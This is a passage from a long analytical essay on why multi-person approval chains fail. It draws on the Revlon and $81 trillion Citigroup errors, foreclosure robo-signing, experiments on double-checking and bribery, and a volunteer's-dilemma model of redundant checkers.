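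First Brands, a maker of car parts, also went bankrupt in September 2025. It had raised money against unpaid customer invoices, and its early bankruptcy filings disclosed an inquiry into whether it had used the same invoices more than once. Prosecutors have since charged its founder, Patrick James, who denies wrongdoing. Until a court decides, the case shows only that those who lend against invoices face the same difficulty as those who lend against car loans.

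### One record or several

The SEC could have exposed Madoff with one reply from DTC. It had the account number, and DTC could have answered without help from any feeder fund, custodian or auditor.

At Tricolor, a single lender could not have found most of the double pledging from its own loan list. Rival lenders had no general duty to share their lists and had commercial reasons to keep their lending private. A bank that also sold Tricolor's bonds could have compared the loans in its warehouse line with those in the bond deal, but it would still have missed a loan pledged to an unrelated lender. A shared register of vehicle identification numbers, which were already in the reports Tricolor sent, would solve this if every lender used it.

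The lenders could have detected the double pledging by comparing a small sample of loans. The bankruptcy trustee's analysis, as the investors cite it, found 31,408 double-pledged loans worth about $548 million, or about a quarter of the $2.2 billion in loans that Tricolor supposedly sold to the bond trusts. If the double-pledged loans were spread evenly, a random sample of ten would have had a 94 percent chance of revealing at least one, provided that every other lender and trust answered when asked about the sampled loans.

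The trustee also found 6,960 loans that did not exist, worth about $135 million, or 6 percent. A lender could have looked for these without help from its rivals by checking vehicle and title records with the state authorities. On the same assumption, a sample of 50 loans would have had about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

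## How sign-off chains in banks became formalities

Tricolor's lenders each lacked evidence that a rival lender had. Inside a single bank, everyone who approves a payment works from the same instructions and can ask to see the same files, yet banks have still made enormous mistakes that two or three people had approved. In some of these cases nobody lied and nobody earned a fee by ignoring a problem, which helps to separate reliance from deception and conflicts of interest as explanations.

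### The four-eyes rule

Under a four-eyes rule, a second person must approve an action before it takes effect. In payments, an employee called the maker enters the amount and destination, and a checker then compares the entry with the instruction. A bank can add a third person, the approver, who reviews the work of both. Citibank calls its three-person version "six-eye" approval.

Requiring a colleague's approval should stop slips, such as an extra zero, and fraud by one person, like a clerk paying himself. It cannot stop two colleagues who agree to steal, and it does nothing if people skip it, as they did with Enron's approval sheets.

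How well a sign-off chain catches errors depends on whether the people in it fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the checker and the approver each miss one slip in ten. If their lapses are unrelated, one slip in a hundred gets past both. But if the maker has misunderstood the form and the other two share his misunderstanding, they see what they would have typed themselves, and every mistake of this kind gets through.

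### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders only $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them the outstanding principal, about $894 million of its own money. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, reconstructed the afternoon's events in his trial opinion of February 2021. The Second Circuit's appeal decision, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), takes most of its facts from that opinion nearly word for word.

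The mistake began with a workaround for paying interest on a Revlon loan. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a part of a newer one, and Revlon owed them interest up to that day. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the other lenders as well. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it, which would trigger everyone's interest payments. Staff would divert the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank, and afterwards rebuild the loan for the remaining lenders.

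Correct and incorrect entries therefore both looked like a full repayment and differed only in a few settings. Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. To hold back principal, users following Citibank's manual had to set the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields to the wash account. The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, set only PRINCIPAL. His mistake is understandable. *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, points out that the screen showed a user clearly directing the principal to an internal ledger account.

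Ravi and the checker, Arokia Raj, worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, but dealt only with Citibank business. The approver, Vincent Fratta, was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. Furman found that all three believed the PRINCIPAL field was enough. Raj reviewed the entry and emailed Fratta for final approval, stating that the principal was going to the wash account. Fratta agreed and repeated the point in his reply. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount. The team expected this warning because the interest was supposed to leave.

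Raj's review could have caught a slip, but Ravi had filled in the form the way they both thought was correct. Fratta then learned from the email only that two colleagues had done what he would have done, so after three approvals the bank still had no evidence of where the principal would go.

Raj examined the entry rather than rubber-stamping it, but he compared it only with what he already believed. At least two other sources could have shown that he was wrong: the manual and the money from Revlon, which had arrived at 4:54 that afternoon and covered only the interest. Comparing that money with the total about to leave would have shown that Citibank was paying out more than a hundred times what it had received, although it is unclear whether Flexcube could show that total before releasing the payment.

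Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $500 million refused, and Furman ruled that they could keep the money. He thought they could reasonably have believed the payment was deliberate, because a bank as sophisticated as Citibank was very unlikely to send almost $1 billion by accident. On that view, the lenders were also relying on Citibank's checks, which they had never seen.

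The Second Circuit vacated Furman's judgment in September 2022, holding that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. The loan had three years to run, and investors thought Revlon so deeply insolvent that they were trading parts of the loan at 20 to 30 percent of face value. The appeal was about who kept the money. The court did not disturb Furman's account of the approvals, and it described the mistake only as a "ministerial error".

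### The $81 trillion entry

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprinted *Financial Times* report, traces the error to four payments for a customer's account in Brazil. A check for possible sanctions violations had blocked them in March. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error.

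The zeros alone can't explain the 81 trillion, because adding zeros to 280 never produces a number that starts with 81. Perhaps one of the four payments began with the digits 81.

Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. The third employee apparently had not been asked to approve anything. The maker and the checker had been looking at an entry form, where a long string of zeros was normal. The third employee was looking at balances, where the same entry put one account at more than 500 times Citigroup's stock market value of about $150 billion. Anyone could see that this was wrong without understanding the backup screen. This explanation is partly an inference, because the published accounts do not describe the employee's job or the exact figure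 that drew attention.

The employee also had an easy task because the error was so large. If it had turned $280 into $2,800, the balances would probably have looked normal. A check on balances can catch an error only after the entry is made. That was soon enough here because the money had moved between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, but in the Revlon case Citibank had already paid the lenders when it found its mistake.

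Citigroup made a similar distinction in its defence. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports the bank's statement that its "detective controls" had promptly found the error and that its "preventative controls" would have stopped any funds from leaving. The second claim is plausible for $81 trillion, which the bank could not have paid anyway. It is less reassuring for sums the bank does have, since its controls in 2020 did not stop the $894 million Revlon payment.

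Other large errors reached Citigroup's books. An internal report counted 10 "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. These were cases in which the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the *Financial Times* that near misses of this size were unusual among American banks. But banks do not have to report them, so outsiders cannot calculate Citigroup's rate or compare it with its rivals'.

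Citigroup has responded by automating. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the Revlon payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that needed automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. The bank repeated that aim to Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*. Automation would have removed the typing in both cases, but both errors also came from people overlooking what the software would do by default. Someone would still have to check that after the typing was automated.

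### Foreclosure affidavits

Jeffrey Stephan's signature was a formality in a plainer sense than Fratta's. He led the team that processed foreclosure documents at Ally Financial, formerly GMAC. Ally was a mortgage servicer, collecting borrowers' payments for the investors who owned the loans. When a borrower stops paying, the servicer can foreclose, which means having the house sold to repay the debt, but in many American states it needs a court order to do so. Servicers usually supported their request for one with an affidavit, a sworn statement of who owned the loan and how much the borrower owed.

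Stephan handled about 10,000 documents a month, the ABA Journal reported. He had to read each one to check that it was accurate and legally justified, then sign it in front of a notary, an official who witnesses signatures. When a borrower's lawyer questioned him, he admitted that he only signed. The magazine calculated that he had 1.5 minutes for each document, but at that pace the work would take 250 hours a month. Working 40 hours a week, he would have had about one minute for each. Ally would have needed roughly ten full-time people to spend ten minutes on each document.

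Stephan's affidavits stated that he had personal knowledge of the facts and custody and control of the loan documents. Neither was true, according to a court filing by the lawyer, Thomas Cox, quoted in emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?* The practice of signing such affidavits became known as robo-signing. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, called the company's conduct "a potential fraud on the court", as National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer* reported.

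Another lawyer had questioned Stephan under oath in Florida before Cox did. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), taken that December, Stephan testified that he and the other managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. Cox questioned him the following June, and Ally halted evictions in 23 states only in September 2010. For nine months, the Florida testimony was available to anyone who knew about the case, but a judge in another state who received one of Stephan's affidavits had no obvious reason to look for it.

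The Federal Reserve, the OCC (which supervises national banks) and the OTS (which supervised savings institutions at the time) then examined 14 servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of the market. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) showed that Stephan was typical. Most of the servicers had procedures that sped up signing without ensuring that the signers had reviewed what they swore to.

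| Party | What others could take its part to mean | What the regulators found |
|---|---|---|
| Servicer's employee | The signer knew the facts | Signers often had not checked the documents |
| Notary | The employee signed in the notary's presence, under oath where the document said so | Some employees signed elsewhere, and some documents recorded an oath that nobody had administered |
| Outside law firm | The servicer stood behind the papers the firm filed | Some firms signed without authority or changed affidavits without the servicer's knowledge |
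| Court | A judge had seen evidence of the debt | Courts often decided on the affidavit without hearing a witness |

The law firm and the judge both relied on the employee's affidavit for information about the debt. The notary's stamp added none, even when the notary did the job properly, because a notary confirms the signature and not the amount owed. The judge therefore saw a document that three parties had handled, but at most one of them, the employee, had checked the account.

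The people who should have noticed also relied on one another. Many servicers hired law firms without investigating them because mortgage investors had put the firms on approved lists. Some assumed that the investors also supervised the firms. Others left that supervision to outside companies that handled defaulted loans, and those companies' employees were also signing affidavits they had not checked. The examiners found no evidence that any servicer had audited how those companies signed documents. Servicers that did monitor their law firms often checked whether the firms were prompt and insured. Internal audits at all 14 servicers missed specific weaknesses.

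A servicer could reply that the affidavits were usually right. The examiners found that the borrowers in the files they reviewed were seriously behind on their payments, and that servicers generally had the papers to prove their right to foreclose. Errors in the affidavits' amounts were typically under $500 and hurt the borrower in only about half the cases.

But checks are meant to catch exceptions, and the examiners also found foreclosures that should have stopped because the borrower was covered by a law protecting members of the armed forces, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had been accepted for a trial period of reduced payments. Someone who looked at the account before signing might have noticed. The regulators could not estimate how many such cases there were. They had read about 2,800 files, some chosen because borrowers had complained. They had not worked through each loan's full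 payment history, so they could have missed defaults that a servicer caused by crediting payments to the wrong account.

On 18 October 2010, Bank of America announced that it had reviewed its court foreclosures and found no problems, but that it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, according to HUD OIG, the federal housing department's inspector general. The bank may have meant that the borrowers really were in default. If so, it was treating the debt as a separate matter from the sworn statements about it.

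Financial incentives explain more of the foreclosure failures than of the two Citigroup errors. The regulators concluded that servicers had put speed and low cost ahead of accuracy, and reading the files would have required hiring people. The judges, however, earned nothing from quick foreclosures. They relied on sworn statements, as courts ordinarily can, and those statements misled them about what the signers knew.

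### How an approval loses its meaning

These cases suggest five steps by which a real check can become a formality. There is good evidence for some of the steps individually, but their order is an inference, because none of the sources follows a single sign-off chain from its beginning.

| Step | Foreclosure affidavits | Revlon payment | $81 trillion entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| More approvals than people can examine | Documented | No evidence | No evidence |
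| Approval becomes the default | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
| A missed error costs the signer nothing | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown |
| Signers do not see the underlying record | Documented | Partly documented | Inferred |
| Earlier signatures count as proof | Documented for courts and for the hiring of law firms | Inferred | Inferred |

High volume is the best-documented origin of sign-offs that became formalities, but only for the foreclosures. Foreclosures had multiplied since 2007, and by 2009 and 2010 the largest servicers were starting or completing more than 25,000 a month. Examiners commonly found too few staff to review, sign and notarise the affidavits. Nothing comparable is known about the workload of Ravi, Raj and Fratta, who were handling an unusual transaction and had instructions written for it. Anna Kooi, an adviser to banks, told Lake that the $81 trillion error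 might reflect poor training, badly set alerts or complacency, and the published facts fit all three.

Under the servicers' signing procedures, documents were approved by default, meaning that they went through unless somebody objected. At Citibank, the defaults on record were in the software, which sent money out unless a user stopped it and filled in zeros unless a user deleted them. The rate at which Citibank's checkers rejected entries would be good evidence of whether they also approved by default, but that rate is not public.

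The lack of a penalty for signers is harder to document, but it seems likely in the case of the affidavits. Most borrowers were in default, so a false claim to have read the file rarely changed the result, and courts seldom called the signer to testify. A signer who skipped the reading would finish sooner and hear nothing more about it. After the Revlon payment, by contrast, regulators fined Citigroup and ordered it to fix its controls, and its chief executive lost his job. But punishing a bank after a rare disaster gives its checkers little feedback on the thousands of ordinary entries they approve in between.

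Inside a bank, the closest thing to primary evidence is the record that an approval is supposed to describe, such as the borrower's account or the amount about to leave the bank. Stephan did not look at the accounts. Raj and Fratta had the settings and an email, which showed what was intended rather than the amount about to be sent.

Organisations' habit of treating one another's signatures as proof is well documented. Judges accepted affidavits, and servicers accepted investors' lists. It is only a guess that people inside Citibank did the same with their colleagues' approvals. Fratta may have trusted Raj's review, but he also shared Raj's belief about the PRINCIPAL field, so he might have approved the entry even if he had seen it before Raj. An approver who had never heard of that field, and saw only that $7.8 million had come in from Revlon and about $900 million was going out, would have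 had a better chance of stopping the payment.

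## Experiments on whether a second checker helps

Nobody can rerun the Revlon payment to learn whether Fratta would have caught the mistake if Raj had not told him where the principal was going, but researchers have made similar comparisons with nurses, students and radiologists. They have some people check alone and others in pairs, or let one partner see the other's answer, and count the errors missed under each arrangement. In most of these studies nobody forges evidence or pays the checkers to look away, so they can show the effect of reliance by itself. The bribery experiments also test what happens when checkers are offered money to ignore errors.

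### Nurses checking drugs

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving a high-risk medicine. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what she has prepared and asks her to confirm it. According to the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, the hospital's records may show a completed double check in either case.

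Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses on children's wards to see whether their double checks were independent. The nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only 1 percent of checks were independent, according to *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024), a guide by the consultancy Human Reliability. Where the rules required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between doing one and making fewer errors.

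This is good evidence that a hospital can achieve high compliance without getting the check it wanted, but weaker evidence about whether double checks work. Nurses skipped so few double checks that there were few unchecked doses for comparison, and they may have skipped them mainly for patients or drugs they thought were low-risk. The study also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because only 1 percent of the double checks were independent.

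Earlier research has the same gap. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of double-checking and found insufficient evidence that it leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons had not defined independent checking or measured how often nurses did it, according to the summary in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites Koyama and colleagues as having shown that double-checking is not effective, which overstates their finding that the evidence for a benefit was insufficient.

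Some results are favourable. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29 percent fewer errors, though the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. Avoiding one error took about 1,160 double checks, which would take nearly 39 hours of the second nurse's time at two minutes per check. This may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill but wasteful for a mild painkiller. The antimicrobial analysis also reports a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking.

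A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, is harder to interpret. Eight of the 30 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug reported at least five errors a year, compared with 24 of the 35 that double-checked only high-alert drugs and 9 of the 24 with no double check. The units with no double check were not significantly different from those that checked every drug. If double-checking were the main cause of the differences, the units without it should have done worst. Perhaps the units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had introduced those checks after serious errors, or perhaps they were more willing to report errors, but the survey cannot separate these possibilities.

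According to the review of their adherence, nurses skip or shorten the check because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that the check is unnecessary. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians, participants had the chance to do the check but completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent completed any other item.

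### Two people watching one machine

Laboratory experiments can measure how much effort each person puts in, which hospital records usually cannot. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a 2016 experiment at the Technical University of Berlin in which 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals and exchanged coolant while watching an automated system that diagnosed problems in the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure.

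Some participants were solely responsible for monitoring the system. Others were told that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that the experimenters would judge only the pair's joint result. Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully verified 112 on average, while people with a partner each verified 85. Counting every diagnosis that either partner verified, pairs covered 125 on average, but the difference from 112 was not statistically significant. Two people who each checked at the solo rate and chose diagnoses independently would have covered about 137.

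Psychologists call this social loafing, or putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. The gap also grew over the 48 minutes, as people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain from adding a partner. The automation also never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they would catch errors.

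Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), tested how well people detected automation failures in two experiments. Participants with a partner found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and even the pair's combined total was no better than one person's. But when paired participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had also found that people checked more when they expected the researchers to track their work and give them feedback.

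For banks, the feedback results suggest that adding a person helps less than making each person answerable for their own checking. Fining or promoting a whole team according to its results is closer to the conditions under which pairs loafed.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, a review of research outside healthcare. They found nine quantitative studies, from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology laboratories, and concluded that none had shown that two people detect errors better than one. Cymek's pairs who expected individual feedback are an exception, and her later inspection experiments provide stronger ones.

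Members of the same research group then compared pairs who checked independently with pairs who checked together. In McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, 198 participants spent 32 minutes looking for misrouted trains. The independent pairs were more accurate. Participants also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. Auditors have to do both, so the results may not fully apply to them. Interruptions had no measurable effect, although nurses often blame them for errors.

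### Reading an image twice

In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read the same mammograms, one after the other. Only three to five in every 1,000 screenings involve a cancer, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. A second reader may therefore find a cancer that the first one missed, but may also flag a healthy breast as suspicious. A clinic can blind the second reader to the first reader's findings or show him what the first reader marked.

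Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, simulated this work with students and other young adults. Participants searched 320 blurry images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and had to ignore the similar letter F. Moving the mouse sharpened one small area at a time, so Cymek could record how much of each image they uncovered and how long they looked. Some worked alone, while others thought they were the first or second member of a team. The blinded experiment had a final sample of 60 people, and the nonblinded one had 57.

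In the nonblinded experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks identified every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly tired. That quarter contained nine targets, so it tested whether the second inspectors were still searching the images themselves.

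| Measure | Alone | First member of a pair | Second member | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant diagnoses fully verified, out of 144 (2016) | 112.3 | 84.6 on average; both worked at once | 84.6 on average; both worked at once | 125.0 |
| Targets found per nine, blinded (2024) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Last nine targets found, nonblinded (2024) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Blinded pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. Two independent solo inspectors should find about 65 percent between them, so knowing that someone else was searching did not make the blinded pairs find fewer targets. The pairs raised more false alarms, three per pair compared with 1.6 per solo inspector, but both numbers are small for 320 images.

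The nonblinded pairs did almost as well. Seeing a partner's correct marks throughout the first 240 images made their second members quicker. They spent seven seconds on each image, compared with nearly nine for the first members, but still found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone. They raised far fewer false alarms than either the first members or the solo inspectors. But the scripted partner never marked a false target, so the experiment could not test whether a second inspector would remove a false mark.

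In other experiments, second checkers were less thorough when they could see the work of a reliable first checker. In a 2022 experiment that Cymek describes, participants did a chemical quality-control task alongside two other jobs. Those who could see a highly reliable partner's ratings verified much less than people working alone, but second inspectors who couldn't see the ratings did not cut back. Pairs in both arrangements still found more defects than individuals. In an older experiment on checking documents, the second person spent less time and missed more errors if the first had been very reliable, but not if the first had been careless.

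These results suggest that a second checker is most tempted to rely on the first when he is busy and the first is usually right. Competent organisations create these conditions. In a materials-testing experiment, researchers told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced, though he actually found only two thirds of the flaws. The description did not make the second inspectors less effective, perhaps because they could see what he had missed, a warning that a bank's checker does not get if he seldom sees a colleague make a mistake.

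Studies of actual double reading have had mixed results, according to Cymek's short review. Some found that it detected slightly more cancers than a single reader did, one found no difference, and another found that false alarms outweighed the extra detections. A study comparing blinded with nonblinded reading found that blinding slightly increased both detections and false alarms. None of these studies measured how hard each radiologist searched, so they cannot show whether the gains were modest because of social loafing or because the remaining cancers were difficult for anyone to see.

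The case for a second reader depends partly on what happens to the extra alarms. A clinic can follow up a suspicious image with another test and accept some false alarms to find more cancers. A bank can hold a payment and telephone the customer. Auditors would find it much harder to treat every doubt this way, because publicly questioning a sound company's accounts could damage the company.

### Bribing two officials instead of one

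A four-eyes rule is also supposed to stop corruption, on the theory that a briber would have to persuade two people and either of them could refuse. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. The instructions did not mention bribery or corruption, but the game had the structure of a bribe:

1. A participant in the role of a company starts each round with 12 units of money and can offer an official up to 12 of them. The experimenter triples the offer, because money is assumed to be worth more to a poor official than to a rich company.
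2. The official accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, she keeps a sum equal to the original offer, and the rest of the tripled amount goes to the public.
3. An official who accepts can then deliver a favour worth 16 units to the company. This costs her 4 units, which stand for the risk and trouble of breaking the law, and costs the public 24. She can also keep the bribe and deliver nothing, which costs the public 4.

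Some participants played for the harm or benefit to other people in the room, and others for changes to a donation to Doctors without Borders. With an offer of 5 units and a single official, who also starts with 12, the results are:

| Official's choice | Company has | Official has | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the offer | 7 | 17 | +10 |
| Accepts and delivers nothing | 7 | 27 | −4 |
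| Accepts and delivers the favour | 23 | 23 | −24 |

Economists think bribery should be fragile because neither side can go to court if the other cheats. An official who cared only about the current round would take the money and deliver nothing, and a company that expected this would offer nothing. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who delivered the favour could hope for another bribe.

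Officials deciding alone completed 25 percent of the possible corrupt deals. Schikora then had two officials decide jointly, with the honest choice winning if they could not agree. The rate rose to 47 percent when each official received the full tripled bribe, and to 42 percent when they had to split it. If the partners had decided independently, the veto should have lowered the rate.

The records of how the pairs decided help explain why. When partners disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. When each official received the full bribe, partners initially disagreed about delivering the favour in 32 percent of deals. Nearly three quarters of those deals still ended in corruption, even though the reluctant official could have blocked them. When partners split the bribe, just over half of the deals they initially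 disagreed on ended in corruption.

In their messages, officials mostly discussed how to earn more. One wrote, "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)." Only about 12 percent of the statements mentioned harm to others, and the partner usually answered these with an argument about future bribes. Pairs were also more likely than single officials to reward a large bribe, which taught the company to keep paying. Schikora concluded that two people were better than one at working out how to make the corrupt relationship last.

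The experiment does not show that a second signature by itself causes corruption. The second official shared the bribe, could exchange messages with her partner and had no way to report her. A reviewer who received no bribe and had never met the first official would face a different choice. Schikora also did not separate the effect of the messages from the effect of deciding jointly.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes rule to the company offering the bribe rather than to the officials. The rule made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In Schikora's experiment, repetition had helped the officials keep a corrupt deal going, so the rule's effect seems to depend on whose decision it covers. A student paper, Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*,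 cites another experiment, by Frank and colleagues (2015), in which the rule increased corruption. Three experiments are too few to settle whether the rule helps, but they show that it does not reliably prevent corruption.

A monitor from outside the deal did better than Schikora's second official, who could only refuse to take part. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor might detect, report and penalise it, which the researchers attribute to people expecting the monitor to expose them.

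However, people may think less of those who check on them. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) had participants report their own performance on a task where they could cheat for money, while a leader decided whether to check the report. Participants thought leaders who checked less were more moral, competent and trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, this benefit appeared only when the cheating did not come at the leader's expense. An audit partner who wants to keep a client's goodwill may feel the same pressure to check less, even if nobody offers him a bribe.

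### From nurses and students to auditors and bank staff

The experimental evidence most directly supports making each checker individually accountable, because the prospect of feedback restored both effort and the advantage of working in pairs. Auditors and bankers get feedback slowly, if at all. The German regulator sanctioned individual EY auditors three years after Wirecard collapsed, whereas Cymek's participants expected to hear their results as soon as the session ended. A bank could shorten the delay by planting false payments among the real ones and telling each checker which false ones they had missed. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of luggage.

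Hiding the first checker's answer also seems sensible, particularly when the second checker is busy. The rail and quality-control experiments support it, while the letter search and the mammogram studies found little difference. It would be easy to try in a payments office, but it would help less where both people misunderstand the same field, as Raj and Fratta did. The Berlin letter search did not test that problem, because its pairs had no shared misunderstanding of what they were looking for.

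Nurses are the closest match for bank staff. They are trained employees who do routine work under time pressure and usually trust their colleagues, and they can look at the prescription as a bank's checker can look at the payment instruction. They completed most of their double checks but did almost none independently, which should worry any bank that measures compliance by counting approvals. Students are less similar. They worked for about an hour with strangers, had no career at stake, and knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more careful than someone approving the hundredth payment of the day.

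Radiologists and auditors both search difficult evidence for something rare. But unlike a tumour, which does not alter the image to escape notice, a dishonest finance director may choose which documents the auditor sees. In all the inspection experiments, both checkers had the evidence they needed, so a second look could reveal the truth. Two auditors given the same false document, such as Harrow's PDF, cannot discover the truth by checking that document twice.

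The experiments therefore provide the most evidence about reliance, less about payment and almost none about skilled deception. They show that people check less when they share responsibility, even if nobody lies to them about the evidence or pays them to ignore it. In Munich, payment led a second official to help wrongdoing instead of preventing it, although the sums were small and the officials risked no punishment beyond the game's fixed cost. Neither result can show whether Andersen's partners were thinking of their fees or of the board's approval when they accepted Fastow's partnerships.

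## Why adding a checker can lower the chance of detection

Suppose three checkers examine the same accounts and each misses 20 percent of frauds. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8 percent of frauds (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). That is 8 frauds in 1,000, compared with 200 for a single checker.

This calculation assumes constant effort, meaning that each checker works as hard with others as alone. It also assumes independence, meaning that a miss by one checker doesn't make a miss by another more likely. The first assumption failed for the Berlin students who monitored a chemical plant in pairs, and the second failed for the three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment. Game theorists have modelled what happens without constant effort, and nuclear engineers have modelled what happens without independence.

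### When each checker can leave the work to another

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit a whole group. He linked it to diffusion of responsibility, the finding by the psychologists Darley and Latané that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

To apply the game to checking, suppose that *N* lenders have each lent money to Harrow, the invented company with a forged bank statement. Any of them can write to Harrow's bank at a cost *c*. If at least one does, the fraud comes out and every lender gains *b*, the loss it avoids. Otherwise, they gain nothing. We assume that *b* is larger than *c* and that no lender can see whether another has written.

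A single lender always writes, because *b* − *c* is more than nothing. With two or more, each would rather leave it to someone else. In what game theorists call the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every lender stays silent with the same probability *q*, and none could do better by changing its own behaviour. The value of *q* follows in four steps:

1. A lender that writes gets *b* − *c* for certain.
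2. A lender that stays silent gets *b* unless the other *N* − 1 lenders also stay silent, so on average it gets *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N*−1)).
3. These amounts must be equal, since otherwise every lender would choose the better option. Therefore *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*.
4. The chance that all *N* lenders stay silent is *q*^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If writing costs a quarter of what it saves, the results are:

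| Lenders | Chance that a given lender stays silent | Chance that nobody writes | Average number who write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 70.7% | 17.7% | 1.46 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 21.4% | 1.43 |

Together, five lenders send more letters on average than one lender would, but more than a sixth of the time they send none. The extra letters are redundant because they come when two or three lenders write at once.

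The lenders don't even benefit from sharing the work. If *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, each lender expects to get 3, however many there are. If they agreed that one lender would always write, that lender would still get 3 and the others would get 4. Assigning the job to one lender therefore makes nobody worse off, but each would prefer that somebody else do it. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational answer only when the players can talk freely beforehand.

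The table overstates the harm done by a second lender, because it assumes that a lender who writes always discovers the fraud. If a lender who writes instead misses 20 percent of frauds, and the costs and benefits stay the same, the same calculation gives an overall miss rate of 20 percent with one lender, 9.8 percent with two, 17.5 percent with three and 23.4 percent with five. Adding a second lender roughly halves the miss rate, adding a third undoes most of that gain, and with four or more the rate is higher than with one.

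The result also depends on each lender not seeing what the others do. If they decided in turn and could see whether anyone had written to the bank, the last would write whenever the others had not, and the fraud would always be discovered. People in a sign-off chain do act in turn, but they see only a signature, which looks the same whether or not the signer examined anything. Attaching the bank's reply to the approval would fix this by showing later signers that someone had checked.

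### What the game leaves out

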